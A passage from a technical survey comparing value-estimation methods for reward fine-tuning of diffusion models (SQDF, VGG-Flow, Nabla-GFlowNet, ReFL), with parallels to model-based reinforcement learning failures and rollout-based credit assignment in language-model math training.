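ReFL and DRaFT reached the highest scores but lost between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the original model's diversity. Errors in predicting the finished image can't be the main reason, because DRaFT scores actual finished images and lost about as much diversity as ReFL. Neither method penalizes drift from the original model. In the Nabla-GFlowNet comparison, ReFL also trained on the reward alone, without the pretraining loss that Xu and colleagues had used to slow overfitting. The loss of diversity therefore looks like reward hacking, which a perfect value estimate would not have prevented.

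Part of the gap in the table also comes from comparing models at different rewards. In two comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3, the rewards were nearly equal. With the preference score HPSv2, VGG-Flow reached 0.386 with a diversity of 18.4, and ReFL reached 0.387 with a diversity of 14.1. With PickScore, VGG-Flow reached 23.21 with a diversity of 20.9, and ReFL reached 23.19 with a diversity of 17.7, but VGG-Flow drifted slightly further from the reference model (an FID of 1,058 against 997). So VGG-Flow preserves more diversity than ReFL at a similar reward, but the difference is much smaller than the aesthetic results suggest.

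*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* adds a KL penalty against drift to two simpler methods, DRaFT and DDPO, varies its strength, and compares the resulting trade-off curves with SQDF's. SQDF mostly gave the best combinations of reward, diversity and match to the prompt. DRaFT with the penalty has no preview error and SQDF does, so an exact reward is not enough to win this comparison. SQDF trains every step, while DRaFT's gradient reaches only the last steps, and this difference may have mattered more than the preview error.

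The same paper reports a larger difference when the true reward function can score only a limited number of images, so the policy trains on a learned substitute. SQDF and an older method, SEIKO, ended with similar aesthetic scores, 7.87 and 7.80. But SQDF's images scored 1.14 on ImageReward, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, while SEIKO's scored −1.69. However, SQDF also used a much stronger drift penalty (α = 1, compared with 0.01 for SEIKO), so the experiment can't separate the benefit of its value estimate from that of the stronger penalty.

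### Trusting noisy previews more

Three ablations increase the influence of previews at high noise, where they are least accurate.

In the first ablation, Liu and colleagues removed the attenuation factor from Nabla-GFlowNet, so that the preview's gradient counted fully at every step. The aesthetic score rose faster, but the images became less diverse and drifted further from the reference model. This would be expected if noisy previews were misleading, but the same thing happened when they kept the attenuation and raised the overall strength of the reward, which makes the drift penalty relatively weaker. Removing attenuation both gives noisy previews more weight and strengthens the reward, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage came from preview error.

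VGG-Flow provides a milder version of the test. By default, it multiplies the preview's gradient by (1 − t)². Liu and colleagues replaced this factor with 1 − t, which makes the gradient five times stronger at t = 0.8 but only 1.25 times stronger at t = 0.2. Training was faster, and the trade-offs between reward, diversity and drift were almost identical. If previews at t = 0.8 had been pushing the policy in a harmful direction, the change should have made the trade-offs worse. Either the previews were good enough for this purpose, or the aesthetic score depended too little on the noisy steps for the previews' errors to affect the results.

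The third ablation removed SQDF's discount. With γ = 1 instead of 0.9, the final aesthetic score was higher, but diversity and the match to the prompt dropped considerably. There are again two explanations. The discount doesn't apply to the KL term, so removing the discount also weakens the drift penalty relative to the reward at early steps.

One detail favours preview error as the explanation. Without the discount, the aesthetic score rose more slowly at first, although the reward gradient was stronger at every step but the last. The stronger gradients were therefore probably pointing in a poor direction. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales its updates, so large gradients from the noisy steps could have outweighed useful ones from the later steps even if both were accurate.

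### Making the previews better

SQDF also has ablations that change the preview itself. Removing the consistency model leaves an ordinary one-step preview.

| Version of SQDF | Aesthetic score | DreamSim diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Without the buffer of stored trajectories | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

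The consistency model raised the aesthetic score by 0.77 after the same amount of training, which suggests that its gradients were more useful. But in the table, diversity falls whenever reward rises. The three versions could lie on the same trade-off curve between reward and diversity, with the consistency model only moving training further along it. Showing that better previews improve the trade-off would require training the version without the consistency model until its aesthetic score also reached 7.87, then comparing diversity.

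Taking more sampling steps can also improve a preview. Two deterministic steps gave much faster progress than one, but four made training unstable, which the SQDF paper attributes to high variance in the gradients. The reward gradient has to pass back through every network call in the preview, so each extra step multiplies it by another matrix of derivatives, and the product can become very large. The most accurate preview may therefore not give the most useful gradient. Methods that only score their previews don't have this problem, which is why Savani and colleagues could use five steps and DenseGRPO could run the sampler to the end.

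### A common form for the methods

Comparisons between whole methods are hard to interpret because the methods differ in many ways. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee et al., April 2026) expresses more than a dozen methods as versions of one loss, which makes their differences explicit.

The optimal policy shifts each denoising step along the gradient of the soft value. Written in terms of the score s, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy samples, this becomes

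s*(x_t) = s_ref(x_t) + ∇V_soft(x_t)/α.

Fine-tuning is then a regression towards s*, with an estimate G in place of the unknown gradient of the soft value. With the weights written slightly differently from the paper, the common loss is

c(t) [ ‖s_θ − (s_ref + w(t)G/α)‖² + k(t)‖s_θ − s_old‖² ],

where s_old belongs to the policy before the latest updates. Methods differ in how they compute G, in how much weight w(t) and c(t) give to each noise level, and in how strongly k(t) discourages abrupt changes.

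The estimates fall into two families. ReFL, DRaFT, VGG-Flow, Nabla-GFlowNet and SQDF differentiate the reward, while DDPO and GRPO use only its numerical value. DDPO and GRPO add random noise ε at a step, complete the image, and multiply ε by the reward r(x_0). Noise that leads to better images gets more weight, so the average of r(x_0)ε points in the direction that raises the expected reward. This works for any reward function, but a single sample gives very little information about the direction.

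These methods tend to give less weight to the noise levels where their estimates are less reliable. Methods that differentiate previews give little weight to high noise, where previews are poor, while the better methods based on r(x_0)ε give less weight to low noise, where their estimates vary most. Lee and colleagues conclude that these schedules mainly compensate for estimation error, whatever reasons the original papers gave. SQDF's reason was that early steps have little effect on the result. Lee and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with a variant of Flow-GRPO that trains only on steps at medium and high noise and outperforms the full version.

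### Bias against variance

Lee and colleagues found in a two-dimensional test that a short lookahead could beat full rollouts. The reference distribution was an equal mixture of three round Gaussians at the corners of a triangle, the reward rose linearly from left to right, and α was 1. The target is then also a mixture of three Gaussians, so its exact score is available at every noise level, and subtracting the reference score from it gives the correct gradient.

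At high noise, the one-step preview's gradient had a large bias. Full rollouts had no bias, according to the paper, but needed many more samples to give a usable estimate. Subtracting the average reward from each sample's reward, as GRPO does, reduced the error without requiring more samples.

The reward is linear, so it has no Jensen gap, and with an exact denoiser the only bias left is the difference between the ordinary value and the soft value. At pure noise, the correct push in this problem is proportional to (2.74, −0.82), because the target favours the lower right corner of the triangle. An exact reference preview gives (3.50, 0), an error of 39%, but averaging any number of reference rollouts would give the same result. The reported contrast between biased previews and unbiased rollouts therefore isn't evidence about blurred images and must have another source, such as errors in the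 trained denoiser or the use of different models for the two estimates.

Short lookahead, which simulates a few steps and then makes a preview, can be more accurate than a full rollout because the preview averages over the remaining randomness, while a rollout samples it and so adds noise to the estimate. Suppose a preview-based sample has a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a rollout has no bias and a standard deviation of 1. With four samples of each, the root-mean-square error is 0.14 for the previews and 0.5 for the rollouts. Rollouts become more accurate only beyond 96 samples. Each rollout also takes more compute than a preview-based sample, so few training runs can complete 96 from every noisy sample.

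Estimators that differentiate the reward also improved faster with additional samples than those based on r(x_0)ε. Other design details mattered less. For a fixed budget, it made little difference whether the sampler branched once into many continuations or several times into a few. Restricting the randomness to selected steps reduced the error, partly because it changes the problem to one where the value is easier to predict.

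The aesthetic results in the first table show the same pattern on a real image model. DDPO, which uses only finished images, gained 0.85 points after 200 updates. Nabla-GFlowNet, which uses biased previews, gained 2.07 with almost the same FID. The comparison somewhat favors Nabla-GFlowNet, because it learns from gradients, which contain more information than the scores DDPO uses, but it shows that a biased estimate can still train a model well.

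It is uncertain how far this extends. The toy problem's linear reward favours previews, because a curved reward would add the Jensen gap to their bias. In the large-scale experiments based on r(x_0)ε, Lee and colleagues kept full rollouts and changed only how they distributed and weighted them, so those experiments don't test short lookahead. *DenseGRPO* compared previews of different lengths on an image model and found that one-step previews gave worse results than using no previews.

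### Correction networks that learn almost nothing

In theory, the correction networks in Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow should remove the bias. Lee and colleagues measured the networks' output in both methods and found it negligible compared with the preview's gradient throughout sampling. When they removed the networks, training took less time, and the trade-offs between reward, diversity and drift stayed about the same.

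Their explanation is that training does little to move the networks' outputs away from zero. Both networks start with tiny weights in the final layer, so their initial output is close to zero. The boundary loss then pushes the output towards zero at the finished image, where zero is correct. At higher noise, where the correction should be large, there are no observed values to train on. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a function that is almost zero everywhere is smooth and satisfies the boundary loss.

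Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow have losses meant to carry information from the finished image to noisier samples, so the result also reflects how well those losses work. One of them in Nabla-GFlowNet is the companion loss at x_t. Liu and colleagues found that switching it off lowered the aesthetic score only from 7.90 to 7.86 and did not change the average HPSv2 score. With ImageReward, switching it off raised the reward from 0.22 to 0.53 but lowered diversity from 39.9 to 35.9. Lee and colleagues found that the companion loss destabilised training when weighted heavily.

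The one exception is an experiment with VGG-Flow on HPSv2.1, in which the complete method had a slightly better trade-off between reward and drift than the version without the correction network. But it needed about twice the memory, and VGG-Flow's results varied more between random seeds than those of the other methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate or larger batches would achieve the same with fewer computing resources.

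These findings show that the existing networks don't learn the correction, but the correction may still be large or useful. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on observed outcomes at every noise level, and the weight given to the correction clearly affected how well the value network fitted those outcomes. In practice, Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow train the policy on an uncorrected preview, so the proof that a perfect correction makes the gradient unbiased doesn't apply to them.

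### Prompts that require the right content

Lee and colleagues argue that these methods achieved good published results despite training on biased gradients because the benchmarks and the low weight on noisy steps together hid the problem. Most of the original experiments used the aesthetic score, which a model can raise by changing colours, lighting and texture. Later steps control these features, and previews are accurate at those steps. The experiments with HPSv2 used prompts for photographs and paintings that made few demands on content. The methods also gave almost no weight to the noisy steps, so errors there were unlikely to cause visible damage.

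The low weight also has a drawback, because a step that gets no useful signal doesn't improve. To show this, Lee and colleagues kept a preference score, HPSv2.1, as the reward but used prompts from GenEval, which ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. A model can't fix a missing object by adding texture at the end. On these prompts, the performance of the original designs dropped sharply.

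Another of their experiments confirms that content depends on the noisy early steps. They took TempFlow-GRPO, a method based on full rollouts, and moved all its branching to the first four of nine steps. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, matching the original method's published result with an estimated fifth of the training compute. The speed-up is approximate because they estimated the original's compute instead of rerunning it, and they also changed the weighting and clipping. Reward-driven training of the early steps, where VGG-Flow's preview counts least, was evidently enough to get the content right.

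Lee and colleagues modified the methods that differentiate previews by giving more weight to noisy steps and replacing the gradient at the preview with the gradient at the finished image, ∇r(x_0), from the same trajectory. Reward rose much faster on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a competitive trade-off between reward and drift.

They then separated the two changes, which makes this the most informative of these ablations. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they trained two more versions with the preview's gradient and linear weights, one of which used exactly the same weights as the new method. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared the two gradients under the same new weights. In each case, the finished-image gradient gave faster progress and a better trade-off between reward and drift. A change in the weight of the noisy steps can't explain this result,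 though it could explain those of the attenuation and discount ablations.

Switching to the finished-image gradient still changes more than the accuracy of the reward. The correct gradient with respect to x_t requires backpropagating ∇r(x_0) through all the remaining denoising steps. That takes too much memory, so the new method leaves those derivatives out and applies the finished-image gradient directly to x_t. In the two-outcome model with r = −x², a sample that ends at +1 would get a gradient of −2, although the true value gradient is zero and changing x_t cannot change the reward. For Nabla-GFlowNet, the switch replaces a blurred image with a sharp one and also drops the derivative of the preview, which may have added noise. The improvement shows that the finished-image gradient is the better training signal on these prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing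 the Jensen gap.

Lee and colleagues also checked for reward hacking. At equal reward, the new versions were about as diverse as the originals. In the GenEval experiment with rollouts, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 0.289 to 0.316, while PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to GenEval's preference for plain, unambiguous images and don't claim that their changes prevent reward hacking.

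Together with the SQDF ablations, these experiments are good evidence that unreliable previews at high noise levels limit what a model learns, especially about content. The evidence is weaker that previews do active harm by making images worse than they would be with no reward signal at those steps. It comes mainly from the attenuation and discount ablations, where a stronger effective reward could produce the same symptoms.

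### Do the errors reinforce themselves?

None of these ablations isolates self-reinforcing bias. They vary the quality of the previews or the size of the weights, but keep the source of the predictions the same. Comparing SQDF, whose predictor is frozen, with Nabla-GFlowNet or VGG-Flow wouldn't isolate the bias either, because the methods also differ in their losses, reward strength and use of stored samples. Lee and colleagues' swap doesn't remove the feedback loop, since the policy produces both the preview and the finished image.

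In the closest test, Liu and colleagues dropped the second-order terms from Nabla-GFlowNet and got better trade-offs. But the next update still computes its target from the changed policy, so this ablation does not remove the slower loop between updates.

VGG-Flow's linear schedule offers slight indirect evidence against strong feedback. In the worked example with a quadratic reward, the loop gain is proportional to the factor on the preview's gradient, so the linear schedule makes the gain five times larger at t = 0.8. Strong feedback would probably have caused instability or extra drift, but Liu and colleagues reported faster training and no worse trade-offs. However, the test used the aesthetic score and may have missed feedback for the same reason it missed bias.

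It would be simple to compare reference and current previews directly with VGG-Flow. One run would use the reference model's velocity for the preview and the other would use the policy's, with the same weights and drift penalty. The two previews estimate different values, which could also explain a difference between the runs, so the developer would need a second experiment to isolate feedback. Halfway through a run with current previews, the developer could split the run into two identical copies and freeze the predictor in one. Both copies would start with the same policy and the same errors. If the copy with the changing predictor then drifted further from the reference model for the same terminal reward, the continuing updates to the predictor would be the cause.

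## Failures of agents trained inside their own learned models

Papers on *model-based reinforcement learning* often report the predicted value alongside the real outcome, which diffusion experiments seldom do. In this approach, an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to each action. It then trains on those predictions or plans by comparing the predicted results of several actions. *Model-free* methods learn only from real experience. Here, the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a rollout is any run simulated with the learned model, even a single step long.

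Agents are trained inside learned models because real experience is harder to collect than simulated experience. In Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent updates its value estimates after each real step and then makes further updates from simulated transitions. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze in which Dyna needed 62,000 steps to find the best policy and Q-learning needed 531,000, although Dyna used about six times as much computation. In a small maze, the model can be a table of observed transitions, which soon becomes exact. Larger environments need a neural network, whose predictions can be wrong.

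### A game in which the monsters stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

For "World Models", Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then froze both networks and used an evolutionary algorithm to train a controller with 1,088 parameters inside the game simulated by the second network. Each predicted frame is drawn at random from a distribution with several peaks, for example one where a monster fires and one where it doesn't. A temperature setting controls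 how much the draws vary.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost every simulated game to the end but did no better than random play in the real game. Choosing the temperature by simulated score would have picked the controller with the lowest real score in the table.

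At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored well and the controller had nothing to learn, so this result isn't really a case of the agent exploiting its model. Ha and Schmidhuber did see exploitation in their early experiments, where the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made half-formed fireballs disappear. Freezing the prediction network didn't prevent these exploits, which were easier to find because the controller's inputs included the network's internal state.

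Raising the temperature made the simulated game less predictable, so tricks that relied on a precise response stopped working. At a temperature of 1.15, the real score was higher than the simulated one, but at 1.30 the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less. Finding the best setting required playing the real game. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest collecting new real games with each improved controller and retraining the model on them.

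### Values for states that don't exist

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had to survive a whole simulated game to get a high score, but an agent that bootstraps can learn a wrong value from a single false prediction, because it updates the value of a real state toward the value of a simulated one. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *hallucinated value hypothesis* for the idea that such updates harm the policy.

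One example is BorderWorld, a grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a border of unreachable squares surrounds the open area. Moving west usually lowers the agent's horizontal position by one. A neural network will probably extend that pattern to the squares beside the border and predict that the agent moves onto a border square.

Suppose the agent stands beside the wall, ten moves from the goal, with γ = 0.9. The best action is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. Walking west into the wall wastes a move and is worth 0.35. If the value network gives the square inside the wall a value of 1, the simulated update moves the estimate for walking west towards 0.9, and the agent prefers walking into the wall to heading for the goal. Real attempts to walk west lower that estimate, but the agent never reaches the square inside the wall. Real experience therefore never directly corrects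 that square's value, and the next simulated update can raise the estimate again.

How vulnerable an agent is to errors in its learned model depends on whether it simulates forwards or backwards and on how many steps each update spans. A backward model predicts which state might have come before a given one.

| Planning method | What a simulated update does | Can a simulated state's value mislead a real state? |
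|---|---|---|
| Forwards, one step | Moves each state's value towards that of the predicted next state | Yes, although later updates may correct the predicted state's value |
| Forwards, several steps | Moves the real starting state's value towards the predicted rewards plus the value of the last predicted state | Yes, and no planning update corrects that last value |
| Backwards, one step | Moves a predicted earlier state's value towards that of the state after it | Yes, if the simulation goes back more than one step |
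| Backwards, several steps | Moves a predicted earlier state's value towards the predicted rewards plus the value of a real state | No |

With an imperfect model, the three older methods failed in BorderWorld, but the last combination, which nobody had tried before, did not. Aminmansour and colleagues saw the same pattern in three standard test environments. Those results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis because looking several steps ahead also spreads reward information faster, which could help even if no values were hallucinated.

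In backward simulation, the model may predict a real state that could never have led to the one it started from, and the update then gives that state an unjustified value. The model's predictions also depend on the policy that collected the data. If two squares lead to the same place, the model is more likely to predict the one the policy visited more often, so Aminmansour and colleagues trained their models on data from a fixed policy.

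### Short rollouts from real states

The more common defence is to simulate forwards for only a few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which uses *branched rollouts*. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and runs for k steps under the current policy, so prediction errors have little time to accumulate.

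They also prove a bound on how much the simulated return (the discounted sum of rewards) can overstate the real one. After combining two of its terms, it is

real return ≥ simulated return − 2r_max [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. The term with ε_π shrinks as rollouts get longer, because more of the simulated experience comes from the current policy. The term with ε_m grows, because more of that experience relies on the model.

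Adding one more step to a k-step rollout improves the bound whenever γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. Once ε_m reaches 0.1, the best length is zero, which means not using the model. The bound is useful only for showing this trade-off, because in the 69-step case it allows the simulated return to exceed the true return by about 1,690 r_max, when no policy can earn more than 100 r_max.

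An earlier version of the bound assumes that the model's error is known only for the old policy, and adds 2ε_π to allow for the change in policy. The best rollout length is then always zero, so Janner and colleagues rely on measurements to justify using the model. They found that its error grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

MBPO also uses an *ensemble*, several prediction networks trained on different resamplings of the data. Each simulated step uses a randomly chosen network, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's errors. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, its model-free counterpart, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but single-step rollouts provided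 much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results even though the model was still fairly accurate, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

MBPO's policy did not appear to exploit the model. Simulated and real returns on the hopper were highly correlated, and in the other environments simulated returns tended to be lower than real ones. MBPO differs from Ha and Schmidhuber's set-up in several ways that could explain this, including short rollouts, an ensemble of models, and continued training on new data from the latest policy.

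Backward simulation can also reduce the model-error term in the bound. *Bidirectional MBPO* simulates in both directions from a real state, and *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the model-error term then grows with the length of the longer branch, not the sum of the two. Ten steps each way therefore give 20 steps of simulated experience with the model-error term of a 10-step rollout.

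### A perfect model that still fails

An agent trained only on the rewards within a short rollout has no incentive to pursue later ones. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an extreme example in which the best policy for the shortest rollouts always takes the short-sighted action. MBPO avoids this by adding the critic's estimate of the last state's value, so that estimate has to be reliable.

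In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and a model trained on it, and found that model error may not be why they fail. Existing methods lower the reward wherever the model is uncertain, on the theory that model error causes the failures. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the environment's true dynamics, which should have removed the problem if that theory were right. The table shows four of their nine datasets, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance.

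| Dataset | Uncertainty penalty, learned model | Uncertainty penalty, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The cause is *edge-of-reach* states. Every rollout starts from a state in the dataset and lasts k steps. Some states take at least k steps to reach under any policy, so they appear only at the end of a rollout. The critic's value for such a state is used as a target for the state before it, but no update starts from the edge state. This is like training only on the transition from A to B in the two-state example. Training then pushes the policy toward whichever edge states the critic overrates.

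Other measurements support this explanation. The simulated rewards stayed below 10, but false rewards would have had to reach around 100 million to explain the exploding value estimates. In a simple two-dimensional environment with exact dynamics, the agent improved at first, then headed for an arbitrary edge state and ignored the reward. Supplying the correct value at edge states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, fixed this.

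Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties had been working by accident. A learned model's uncertainty is highest far from the data, where edge states also tend to lie, so the penalty discouraged the policy from going there. With perfect dynamics there is no uncertainty, and the penalty disappears. Their method, RAVL (reach-aware value learning), instead applies pessimism to the value by training an ensemble of critics and using the lowest estimate as the target. The critics' estimates differ most for states they have never trained on, so the lowest estimate there is usually well below the average.

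The perfect model caused the collapse only in combination with short rollouts and a fixed set of starting states. Running it to the end of each episode would have amounted to ordinary learning from real experience, without edge states.

### When simulated experience makes learning worse

MBPO was designed to avoid long rollouts, but it still fails on some standard tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared it with soft actor-critic on two collections of simulated robot tasks that use the same physics engine. MBPO did better on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, where researchers usually test it. On 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite it generally did worse, and on six of them it never improved on its random starting policy. ALM, which uses a different model and a different model-free base, showed a similar split.

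In MBPO, 95% of each training batch is simulated. On one task, where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share of simulated data severely hurt performance. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs without finding one that worked consistently. When they gave MBPO a perfect one-step model, it learned on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still didn't learn faster than soft actor-critic. They concluded that the gap was fundamental, though they noted that DreamerV3, another agent that trains on its own predictions, does very well on the same collection of tasks.

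Barkley and Fridovich-Keil revised that conclusion in a later paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), which traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. MBPO uses one network to predict both the next state and the reward, and on these tasks their scales differed so much that the network barely learned the reward. Predicted rewards clustered near zero, and because simulated data dominated training, the critic learned to assign low values to everything. The network also predicts the next state as a change from the current one instead of predicting it directly, which made its predictions on these tasks much more uncertain.

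Rescaling the two targets separately and predicting the next state directly fixed most of this, but neither change was enough alone. The repaired method beat soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, and it kept MBPO's good results on Gym. Both remaining failures involve a hopper with a contact sensor whose readings change abruptly. Removing the sensor let the repaired method match soft actor-critic on one of them.

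Pessimism didn't help here. On the standing task, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested M2AC, which filters out uncertain predictions and lowers their rewards, and MACURA (*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, 2024), which adapts the rollouts to where the model is reliable. Neither beat a random policy until the model was repaired. A penalty guards against values that are too high, but these rewards were already too low, so the policy had no inflated estimate to exploit. It failed because the simulated data outweighed the real rewards.

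### One network for actions, predictions and values

Recent robot systems use a single network to choose actions, predict their results, and estimate value. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, fine-tunes a video diffusion model with two billion parameters. Given the current camera images and an instruction, the model generates a short sequence of arm movements, the camera images expected afterwards, and the value of the resulting state. It learns values from the observed outcomes of whole attempts, so it doesn't bootstrap from its own value estimates.

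Sharing a network could have caused the imbalance that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found, since an image contains thousands of numbers and a value is only one. *Cosmos Policy* rescales the value and copies it across a whole frame of the video representation, so the value has as many entries in the training loss as a camera image. This probably keeps the image entries from outweighing the value.

The researchers at first trained the real robot's network only on successful demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to predict mistakes, such as the gripper losing hold of the slider on a plastic bag. They then fine-tuned a copy on 648 real attempts, including failures, and used that copy for planning. The original network proposes several action sequences, and for each one the copy predicts three futures and five values per future. The planner checks whether most of these 15 values predict success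 or failure and averages only the values in the majority. The robot then carries out the sequence with the best average.

On two difficult tasks, picking up scattered candies and putting candy in a resealable bag, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points. Predicting the value directly from the action, without generating the future images, worked less well. The gain shows that the predictions were useful for ranking actions, but measuring the gap between predicted and real success would require counting how often the robot failed after the planner had predicted success.

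*Cosmos Policy* also limits exploitation, because planning only chooses among the original network's proposals and doesn't train that network to raise the predicted value. Maximisation bias can still affect the choice, but the policy cannot move step by step towards the predictor's worst errors.

### How far the comparison with diffusion holds

Diffusion fine-tuning avoids two of these failures, because the transitions are known and the developer can score finished images. A mistake at one denoising step becomes part of the image the policy produces, so the training data cannot drift away from real outcomes as a 500-step hopper simulation can. Predicted rewards can collapse towards zero only if the developer trains a substitute for an expensive reward function.

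Using previews brings back the problem because a prediction replaces the remaining steps. If the policy never produces a particular blurred preview as a finished image, scoring real outputs never corrects that preview's reward. This makes the preview similar to the square inside the wall in BorderWorld.

The closest parallel is the perfect-model experiment of Sims and colleagues, whose agents also had exact transitions and stopped looking ahead too early. But their value estimates exploded because of bootstrapping, which scoring a frozen preview doesn't involve. A correction network could fail as their critic networks did if a developer trained it only on steps from t = 1 down to, but not including, t = 0.6, and used its estimate at 0.6 as a target. Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow train on trajectories that reach the finished image, where the reward is known, so they don't use targets from noise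 levels they never train on.

The risk of optimising against a predictor carries over more directly to fine-tuning. SQDF's frozen consistency model has the same role as the learned Doom game, where the controller could influence the model's predictions but not change the model itself. ReFL's updates can also change the predictor.

Ensembles transfer least well of the defences. They work because networks disagree where they lack data, but preview error can occur even when they agree. A hundred perfect denoisers would all predict the same blurred mean, so taking the lowest of their scores would not reduce the error.

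Backward updates suit diffusion fine-tuning better than they suit robotics. A developer doesn't have to learn a model of earlier states, because adding noise to a finished image x_0 produces a suitable x_t at any noise level. A value network trained to predict r(x_0) from that x_t has only observed rewards as targets, not the values of simulated states. The stitched critic is trained this way, although its estimates can become less reliable as fine-tuning moves the policy away from the images the critic learned from.

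## Language models that estimate value from their own continuations

Language models estimate the value of a partial solution from rollouts instead of previews. A program compares each rollout's final answer with the known one. Because it scores only complete answers that the model wrote, the estimate has no Jensen gap. The estimate can still mislead training if the model is too weak to complete a good partial solution. The risks grow if a developer replaces the rollouts with a trained network or bases the reward on the model's own answers instead of known ones.

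### Counting correct endings

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO's critic with rollouts. For a partial solution s, the current policy writes K continuations, and the estimate is

V̂(s) = (number of correct answers) / K.

The credit for a reasoning step from s to s′ is V̂(s′) − V̂(s), the change in estimated success rate. If three of nine rollouts started before a step succeed, and six of nine started after it do, every token in the step gets a credit of 1/3.

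The average rollout score is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value at s. The current policy generates each rollout, and a trusted checker scores it like any other finished answer, so the expected score of a single rollout equals that value. Averaging more rollouts only reduces the noise.

Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on competition problems (the MATH dataset) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K). Each iteration of their method took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one in two-thirds. The smaller model's accuracy rose as the number of continuations sampled from each step (K) increased from one to three to nine.

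They also measured the accuracy of PPO's critic, using the average outcome of 256 rollouts per state as the true value. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But when used to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variance just by predicting which problems are hard, whereas credit assignment depends on the much smaller differences between steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is least like its training data. Rollout estimates became more accurate there, because the outcome is nearly settled.

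### Step labels from rollouts

An earlier method, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), used rollouts to train a *step scorer* (usually called a process reward model), a network that rates each step of a solution. The rollouts supply the labels, so nobody has to label steps by hand. PPO with these scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the scorer to choose among finished answers raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%.

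Later work reduced the number of rollouts needed for labeling or made the labels more detailed. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) searches for the first error by running rollouts from the middle of a solution. If any rollout succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. With eight rollouts per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 rollouts instead of 128. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trained a scorer on about 200,000 solutions to predict the success rate instead of a yes-or-no label.

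### Good steps that the policy can't finish

An unbiased estimate of the policy's value can be a biased estimate of whether a step is sound. Suppose a step starts the right approach to a problem, but the policy completes it correctly only 5% of the time. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) samples eight rollouts at each step, and all eight would fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require 59 rollouts.

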